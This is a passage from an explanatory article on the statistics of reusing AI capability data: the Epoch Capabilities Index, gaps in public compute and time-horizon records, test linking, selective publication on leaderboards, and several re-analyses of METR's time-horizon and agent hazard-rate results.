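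A reuser should also take all values from the same edition of the index. Epoch AI re-estimates every value jointly when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, while the November edition gives it 169. Subtracting the earlier value from Fable 5.2's 174 in the November edition would give a jump of 8 points instead of 5.

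Lee also gave separate scores for different fields. GPT-6 Astra had 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. These scores are useful for comparing models with each other. In *Domain-specific ECI*, however, Epoch AI rules out using them to plot progress in mathematics against progress in software, because of how it calculates them.

The overall index is meant for studying trends. With it, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved at a steady rate for long stretches, but that their best-fitting line bends in April 2024, after which capability rises 1.95 times as fast. To check how reliably their procedure detects such a change, they ran it on artificial data that contained no acceleration. It wrongly detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They conclude that the procedure is useful for flagging a possible acceleration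 but needs other evidence to confirm it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's figures also suggest an acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ECI values and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the others. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with 62 per cent for the median single benchmark. This is good convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense, but for a fairly narrow kind of ability. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI cautions that models are easier to train on programming and mathematics because software can check the answers, and that progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

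The index is also hard to translate into practical terms. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that Epoch AI can combine so many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside unit such as human working time, but that this makes the result harder to interpret. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless and recommends only comparisons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for employees. A gap of 20 points is good evidence that one model is better than another at the sort of thing benchmarks test, but an employer can't tell from a score of 174 what the model can do.

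### What the pool leaves out

Published scores reflect which models interest evaluators, which benchmarks they can afford to run, and what developers choose to disclose, rather than a sampling design. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI explained that it prioritises leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. It also said that training compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

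*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) shows how much such gaps can matter. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones by relating capability to training compute, but found that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The paper instead audits that record up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 models, 27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights. Compute estimates exist for 43 of the models and METR time horizons for 26. Costa's counts imply the following overlap between these two groups.

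| What the public record contains | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Only seven models in the sample have both a time horizon and a compute estimate. None of the open-weight models has a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models lack a compute estimate, including every closed model released in 2026.

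The gaps in these data follow the developers' disclosure policies, so they do more harm than random gaps, which would leave cases that still resemble the whole. The seven complete cases are all closed models and cluster in time, so a line fitted to them gives no direct evidence about open models or the closed models of 2026. Software that fills in missing values would not help much. Estimating an open-weight model's time horizon from its compute would require assuming that the relationship among the seven closed models also holds for open ones, and whether it does is what the analyst wanted to find out.

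Ho and colleagues faced the same obstacle when they estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given capability. They first had to know how capability grows with compute when the training method stays the same, and they had enough data for only three families of models, all Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls sixfold a year. The estimates from the first two families are about fivefold and fourfold, the estimate from the third is twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no change to fiftyfold. The range is wide because there is so little data, and quoting only the sixfold estimate leaves out this uncertainty.

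By Costa's count, 52 of 71 quantitative results (73 per cent) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so a mistake in either could affect them all, and Costa does not treat them as independent confirmations. The count may also overstate METR's contribution. METR publishes two horizons per model, for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, so 52 results could come from only 26 models. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 results, or 58 per cent.

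The audit is one author's preprint. Costa chose many of its 62 models because they had the records needed for the planned forecast, and lists four known omissions. The percentages therefore describe this collection rather than all published AI results; Epoch AI's pool, for instance, draws on far more benchmarks. The split between closed and open models is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere, since Epoch AI reports the same shortage of compute data.

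### Linking an old test to a new one

Trends can also break when evaluators replace a test. Exam boards face this problem every year, because this year's paper may be harder than last year's. They solve it by linking: some candidates or questions appear in both versions, and the board uses them to work out which new score corresponds to which old one. The equivalent in AI is to run the same models on both versions and fit a line:

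new score = a + β × old score

If β is 1, the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount, and an analyst can join the two series by subtracting a constant. If β is anything else, the new version also widens or narrows the score differences between models, and subtracting a constant leaves a false change in the trend.

METR replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. Costa compared the seven models in the record that have results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, so horizons that doubled every six months by the old measure would appear to double every five months by the new one. An analyst who used old results for the early years and new results for the later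 ones could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

Costa's other comparison is between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, on six shared models. Here the slope depends on how the analyst writes the scores:

| How the analyst expresses the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar scale based on the normal curve | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
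| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

Suppose, for example, that the better of two models leads by 90 per cent to 80 on the old test and by 73 to 55 on the new one. In percentage points, the lead has grown from 10 to 18, a slope of 1.8. In log-odds, it is about 0.8 on both tests, a slope of about 1. Log-odds suit scores that cannot go above 100 per cent, and the ECI formula uses them, but that alone does not make them correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test, not as a comparison of two versions of one exam.

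Six or seven models are too few to estimate either slope precisely. With samples of this size and noise, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it is about 25 per cent. For the small departure seen between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the chance was 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent rate of false alarms. The log-odds slope of 0.976 (confidence interval 0.793 to 1.159) is therefore weak evidence that the two tests differ by a simple shift. Costa estimates that an evaluator would need 23 shared models for the MMLU comparison and 31 for METR's to detect a departure of 10 per cent. Costa's method also treats the old scores as free of error, which usually makes a slope look smaller than it is, so METR's new tasks may stretch the scale by a factor of more than 1.2.

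Evaluators could use fewer models if they chose ones that range from weak to strong, because these give a much better estimate of the slope than six models with similar scores. Costa suggests keeping a standing panel of open-weight models, which anyone can run again whenever a test changes.

### Selective publication

A different problem arises when low scores go unpublished, which makes the average too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may selectively report results that favour their models. It tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

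Even an independent leaderboard may show only some of the models tested on it. Chatbot Arena users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and these votes produce ratings like those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, reported that a few developers had been privately testing several unreleased versions and could leave the weaker results unpublished. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models, that it was not unfair to a company if a rival chose to submit more of them, and that it made no sense to list models the public could not use.

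The ratings could be too high even if the operators are right about fairness. Suppose two versions of a model both deserve a score of 70, but each gets either 67 or 73 by chance, with equal probability. The better of the two scores is 73 in three cases out of four, so a company that publishes the better one will report 71.5 on average. The excess grows with the number of versions. The table assumes equally good versions with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 3 points, which is about what a 200-question benchmark gives.

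| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 4.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors | 6.0 |

In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Versions that answer the same questions also share some of their luck, so on an ordinary benchmark chance adds less to that lead than it would if each version's luck were independent.

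Retesting the winner removes the bias, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to the new score. Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If a company chose its winner after 1,000 votes and the site then collected 9,000 more, pooling all of them would leave only a tenth of the original excess. A rating from well after the release, when most of the votes are new, is therefore a better choice for reuse than the one in the launch announcement.

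The ECI does not include ratings of this kind, since its formula needs scores between 0 and 100 per cent. But a developer can just as easily try ten prompts or ten versions on an ordinary benchmark and report the best, or leave a disappointing benchmark out of the model card. The effect on a trend depends on whether this practice has changed over time. If developers have always inflated their scores by about the same amount on the index's scale, the line is too high but its slope is right. If they now test more versions before each release than they did in 2023, some of the apparent progress comes from selection. Outsiders can't correct for this, because developers don't publish how many attempts they discarded.

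Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind, which raises the score every time the test is run, so repeating the test doesn't correct it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open models lag behind closed ones, and a policy analyst who measures that lag with published scores would understate it too.

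Analysts can add their own selection effect when they plot the frontier. They keep only the models that set a record on release, and a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate happens to be too high. The trend line depends less on any one lucky result if analysts use the uncertainty interval for each record-holder or fit the trend to several leading models at each date.

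## METR's task records re-analysed

Unlike most evaluators, METR publishes a file with one row per run, giving the AI model, the task, whether the run succeeded and how long the task takes a skilled human. Outsiders can use it to recompute METR's headline figures or see how they change under a different statistical model.

People who forecast AI progress rely heavily on these results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used the same data for a less demanding purpose than forecasting models that do not exist yet. It was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world, so METR wanted to express models' abilities in human terms.

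### From runs to a time horizon

Most of the re-analyses use the second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR recruits software engineers and times them, typically over about four attempts per task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the engineers get the same instructions as the AI, and the same program scores both. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes.

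If no engineer completed a task, or METR never asked one to try, a researcher estimates how long it would take a human, sometimes with an expert's help. Researchers estimated the times for 29 per cent of the tasks, including most of the long ones. METR (2026) noted on releasing version 1.1 that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. Most models use the same scaffold, though Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* mentions slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR records each run as a pass or a fail and fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

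probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This has the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Here h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80 per cent horizon, the bracket equals 1/4. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8 has an 80 per cent horizon of 120 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes. With the same 50 per cent horizon and a slope of 1.2, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 38 minutes. Anyone who reuses an 80 per cent horizon therefore relies on METR's estimate of the slope as well.

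METR's software finds the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones. To calculate confidence intervals, METR redraws families, tasks and runs at random many times and repeats the fit each time. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which gives the doubling time. With the first version of the test, the doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

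Very few tasks help determine the newest models' time horizons. In 2025, the best models' horizons grew from one hour to four, and shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that only 14 tasks had human times in that range. METR added longer tasks in version 1.1, but by March 2026 even those were almost too easy to measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the specific number literally.

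### Four growth curves through the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the growth over time together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but Moss let difficulty vary around an average for each length and estimated the amount of variation from the runs.

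Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability. A straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the results about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average dates at which the 50 per cent horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding.

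| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For 125 years, the 95 per cent interval for the date runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic curve. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which shape is right. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from Moss's initial assumption.

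A member of METR's team replied under the post that the records go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of these shapes would probably fit the older models badly. Moss refitted all four shapes to the longer series. They still fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve fitted the change of pace after the oldest models well. The objection was reasonable, but the older data did not make the forecasts more reliable. The date for automated coding that someone reads off METR's chart still depends largely on the shape they choose.

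The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate for version 1.1. Moss therefore confirmed METR's description of recent growth but undermined a popular use of it.

### Which task times did somebody measure?

Moss's other main finding was that METR's 80 per cent horizons were roughly ten times too long. The argument is based on the fact that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose one-hour tasks are equally likely to be easy, of average difficulty or hard, and a model succeeds on 95, 80 and 35 per cent of them respectively. Its success rate on a one-hour task picked at random is then only 70 per cent, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. To succeed on 80 per cent of randomly picked tasks, the model needs tasks shorter than an hour.

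METR had reported an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random, and argued that the random tasks are the ones that matter in practice. Moss believed that METR's method described tasks of average difficulty and so left out the effect of the hard ones.

METR's team answered that it did not. Their curve uses every run on every task of a given length, hard or easy, so its slope already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but thought that METR's figure matched neither definition exactly. That still left a large gap to explain between METR's 80 per cent horizon for the newest model on Moss's chart, which was 42 minutes, and Moss's figure for random tasks, which was about 5 minutes.

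A statistician who does some work with METR suggested a cause. Each row of METR's file has a field called "human_source", which contains "baseline" if engineers completed the task under timed conditions and "estimate" if nobody did. Moss had used the file mostly unchanged and had not separated the two groups. The statistician recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

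Errors of that size can shorten an 80 per cent horizon even if the model's behaviour stays the same. A model that solves every task under an hour and fails every longer one would solve all the 30-minute tasks if the times were accurate. But if the times were guesses, and a third of the tasks labelled 30 minutes really took two hours, the model would solve only two thirds of that group, and its 80 per cent horizon would fall below 30 minutes. Moss's analysis used a single number for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so it treated bad guesses as real differences in difficulty and applied the extra spread to carefully timed tasks as well.

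The statistician's separate Bayesian model, which handled the two groups differently, gave recent models 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The choice of data probably accounted for part of the increase, since the 50 per cent horizons were often somewhat longer too. Moss agreed that the column could plausibly explain the shorter horizons. But the statistician had looked at Moss's code only briefly and called the explanation a guess. Nobody in the discussion reported rerunning Moss's analysis with the groups separated, so the size of the correction is unknown.

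Whether the guesses belong in the calculation depends on how the result will be used. A researcher who wants to know how a model does on tasks that truly take 30 minutes should remove the error in the guesses. A manager deciding whether to give an AI a job usually has only a guess of how long the job takes, so the error is part of the manager's risk.

Moss warned that the analysis treated the human times as exact, which made its intervals too narrow. METR's file gives a single time for each task, so Moss could not see how much individual engineers differed. But the file did show which times were estimates, under a label that Moss admitted was not especially clear.

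### How much each modelling choice matters

Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, examines METR's own method. It begins with a mistake that METR had just corrected. The curve-fitting software had penalised steep slopes. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it had no good justification and made every curve shallower than the data warranted.

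The penalty made the curve too shallow, which made strong models' horizons too long and tended to make weak models' too short, exaggerating the difference between them. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50 per cent point lies near the longest tasks in the data, and a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50 per cent at too long a task length. Correcting the penalty on 3 March lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and generally raised the 80 per cent horizons.

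Barry then tried other defensible choices. The table shows their effect on recent models.

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different success curve | up to 35% shorter | up to 100% longer |
| Use only the private tasks | mostly within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 | shorter for most recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter | little change |
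| Correct for errors in the human times | about 30% shorter, but anything from 0 to 60% | about 20% longer, but anything from 0 to 50% |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | not given separately |

Barry's alternative curves included one from survival analysis, which treats a failed run like a death. The type of curve matters because METR's formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower. To show this, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

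About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones in question. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks in which the model has to make something run faster or better. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that its predecessor had never managed. It also does well on similar problems elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change a horizon, rather than contamination.

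Barry is least sure about the human times. By the note's estimate, 80 per cent of single attempts by engineers fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. The longest times in the file are also likely to be too long, because the extreme values in noisy data tend to include the biggest overestimates. A model that passes several "20-hour" tasks may then get credit for completing 20-hour tasks when they really take 12 hours.

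The errors in the human times cannot be removed, so Barry ran simulations that added more. The extra errors lengthened the horizons on average, and Barry extrapolated backwards to guess what error-free times would give. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain changed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from nothing to 150 per cent. On average, the correction reduced the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private tasks.

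Barry correctly notes that reasonable choices generally give estimates within METR's published confidence intervals. But most of these choices lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons, so the centre of the interval is probably too high. Quoting "12 hours" without the interval gives a number near the upper end of Barry's alternatives.

### What a tenfold jump means between 2 and 30 minutes

On METR's chart, a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. These rises are equal steps in ability only if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve that could be steep for some task lengths and flat for others, with the same shape for every model.

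The curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Human time predicts AI success well across the whole set, but not within that interval.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 0.8 would, by METR's formula, solve 14 per cent of 30-minute tasks. But if 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 3-minute ones, it might solve 45 per cent of them. A small improvement would then raise that to 50 per cent and the horizon from 3 minutes to 30, although the model could do little that it couldn't do before. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take a much larger improvement, because difficulty rises steeply again.

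The flat stretch mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons METR put between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. For the strongest models, their curves nearly coincide with those from a version of METR's formula in which all models share one slope. Barry had also found that this version predicts best. A claim that the horizon went from 4 minutes to 15 in 2023 is therefore less well supported than a comparison between horizons of 2 and 8 hours.

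Their results also bear on Moss's tenfold gap. The fuller of their two statistical models averages over hard and easy tasks, as Moss recommended, but lets the spread in difficulty vary with task length. If averaging alone made 80 per cent horizons ten times shorter, this model's curves should have fallen well below the simpler model's, but for the strongest AI models they did not. The gap is therefore probably due partly to Moss's use of a single spread for tasks of all lengths, though the estimated times may also contribute.

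To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results they had left out. On average, both of their statistical models were more accurate than the shared-slope version of METR's formula on all 12 measures they used. The gains for most individual AI models were too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for an improvement comes from pooling results across AI models.

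They also found that repeated runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. If the runs were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of runs by one model on one task should have been all passes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A model usually either can do a task or can't, so an analyst who counts eight runs as eight separate pieces of evidence will be too confident.

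One result is reassuring for people who use METR's chart to follow progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled the estimates to match the chart. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer than that of their own corrected horizons. METR's numbers therefore seem to measure relative ability well, even where they measure minutes poorly. Cronbach's rule is that researchers validate an interpretation of a test, not the test itself, and the evidence here supports reading the chart as an ability scale better than it supports reading it as hours of human work.

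Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real software work and that the human times are comparable across tasks. Neither assumption is safe outside software. They cite a METR study of video understanding and a separate study of a broad range of work tasks that both found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is no basis for predicting how an AI will do on 12 hours of legal or clinical work.

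### What survived

METR treats each human time as exact. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

The horizons themselves moved much more. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14 per cent. If the times have a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Averaging only the engineers who finished a task probably understates how long it would take most people, because it leaves out those who gave up or ran out of time. Accounting for these failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Barry's correction for noise lowers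 the best models' horizons, and nobody has yet shown the combined effect of the two corrections.

The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios. If every human time is half as long as it should be, correcting the times changes horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours to 2, 4 and 8, and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have caused such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger engineers, whose times on long tasks would then be too short compared with everyone else's times on short ones. METR's public files lack the data needed to test this, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for it.

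None of the re-analyses overturned METR's main finding that horizons on these tasks have grown fast and roughly exponentially. Moss and ErnestScribbler got nearly the same doubling time, and Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the trend. Their near-perfect match also supports the order and spacing of the models on METR's chart. But the re-analyses undermined horizons quoted to the hour and the idea that a tenfold jump always means the same gain in ability. Analysts disagree even about whether METR's 80 per cent horizons are too long or too short. For forecasts several years ahead, the records are consistent with both steady doubling and acceleration, and Moss could not rule out a levelling-off.

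### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR published its next results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. An outside reading of version 1.1, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), had already put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

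The new tasks address the complaint that the old set had too few long ones. Version 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few above eight, so a single hard task could move the estimate for the best model by hours. The new set includes tasks long enough for newer models to fail, so the curve is fitted to data on both sides of the 50 per cent point. The fit should then depend less on how often a model fails a one-minute question.

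METR also partly answered the objection that it tests only tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but anyone reusing the data should not apply the 27-hour figure to work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a research direction.

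Longer tasks do not by themselves resolve the criticism of estimated human times, and may make it more serious. Few engineers will spend a week on a test, and fewer will finish, so researchers have to estimate more of the times, as the statistician who pointed Moss to the "human_source" column had predicted. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned that difficulty might rise more steeply or more gently beyond the range of the old tasks. If difficulty levels off again at 40 or 80 hours, horizons will rise sharply when models reach that range, much as they did between 2 and 30 minutes.

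The change of tasks also makes it unsafe to join the old figures to the new ones, as Costa found between METR's first two versions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks. Comparing that with November's 27 hours gives a doubling time of seven or eight months, half the speed METR reports. Barry got 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model after correcting for noise and dropping the public tasks. Starting from that figure gives a doubling time of slightly under four months, which is close to METR's 3.6, though the agreement may be luck.

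## The same records used to ask whether agents fail less as they go on

METR collected its runs to measure how long a task an AI model can complete. Other researchers have since used the same file to ask whether an agent's risk of failing changes while it works. The answer affects whether a fresh agent should take over partway through a long job. A handover would help if mistakes pile up, do harm if the agent gets more reliable as it works, and make no difference if the risk stays the same.

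### A half-life for AI agents

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 10 minutes completes 50 per cent of 10-minute tasks and 25 per cent of 20-minute tasks. Its hazard rate is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.07 per minute.

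In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that METR's first data release follows this pattern. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, not how long the agent takes, so a model's 50 per cent time horizon is also its half-life. The pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of many small steps and the agent had to get every one right. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate.

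If the hazard is constant, the 80 per cent horizon must also be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time were 15 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon and 59 minutes for the 50 per cent horizon, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. For six models, Ord's constant-hazard curves fitted roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. Ord did not formally compare the fits and called for such a comparison.

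The people METR timed did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded on about half the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20 per cent. Ord thought that people might recover better from mistakes, or that the group might simply have mixed people of different ability.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

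In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest model in the statistics of survival:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^c)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale and c is the shape. The hazard is constant if c is 1, falls if c is below 1 and rises if c is above 1. The estimate of c was below 1 for every AI model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord found this convincing and gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

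The two curves give different predictions away from the 50 per cent point. With a constant hazard, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 84 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. With a shape parameter of 0.6, it completes 74 per cent of the 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of the four-hour tasks. Its 99 per cent horizon is 52 seconds with a constant hazard and 3 seconds with a shape parameter of 0.6.

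METR's curve fitted slightly better than Hamilton's, and METR later found that the two predict results on unseen tasks about equally well. But the 99 per cent horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's, and Ord concluded that such horizons are deeply uncertain. METR (2026) had warned in January that nobody can estimate them without much larger and better sets of tasks.

### Why the curve cannot settle the question

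Hamilton and Ord inferred what happens during a task from a curve that compares different tasks. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this inference fails.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half, regardless of task length. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Overall success | Average hazard per minute |
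|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 93% | 72% | 0.033 |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 0.014 |

The last column is the hazard an analyst would calculate from overall success alone, −ln(success rate) / t. It falls by more than half, although the agent's hazard never changes during any task. At 100 minutes the agent almost never completes the harder tasks, so nearly all its successes come from the easier ones, where its hazard was low from the start.

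Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord had mentioned it in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao works out which hazard shapes are compatible with METR's curve, which has a slope β. The hazard within each task has a shape k, which works like Hamilton's c but describes one task instead of the whole curve. If tasks differ only by a multiplier on the hazard, a curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. A slope of 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazards all fall slightly (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2). A slope above 1 rules out a falling hazard, but a rising hazard is possible whatever the slope.

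This problem would remain even if METR had measured the curve perfectly, with exact human times and unlimited tasks. Statisticians call it a problem of identification, meaning that different answers to a question predict exactly the same data. METR's estimated task times are a separate problem of data quality. Better timing would reduce that problem, but it would not show whether agents fail less as they go on.

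A reuser could therefore go through all the checks that government statisticians recommend, from the original purpose to the documentation, and find nothing wrong. The reuser can find the problem by writing down the rival answers and working out what data each would produce. Zhao did this with artificial data in which every task had a constant hazard. A Weibull curve fitted to the data had a shape parameter of 0.53, which anyone following Hamilton's method would have read as a steeply falling hazard.

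The curve is still useful for METR's original purpose and for some others. Someone who hands out four-hour tasks of unknown difficulty can use it to get a reasonable estimate of how often agents complete them, but not to decide whether to replace the agent after two hours.

### What a second run adds

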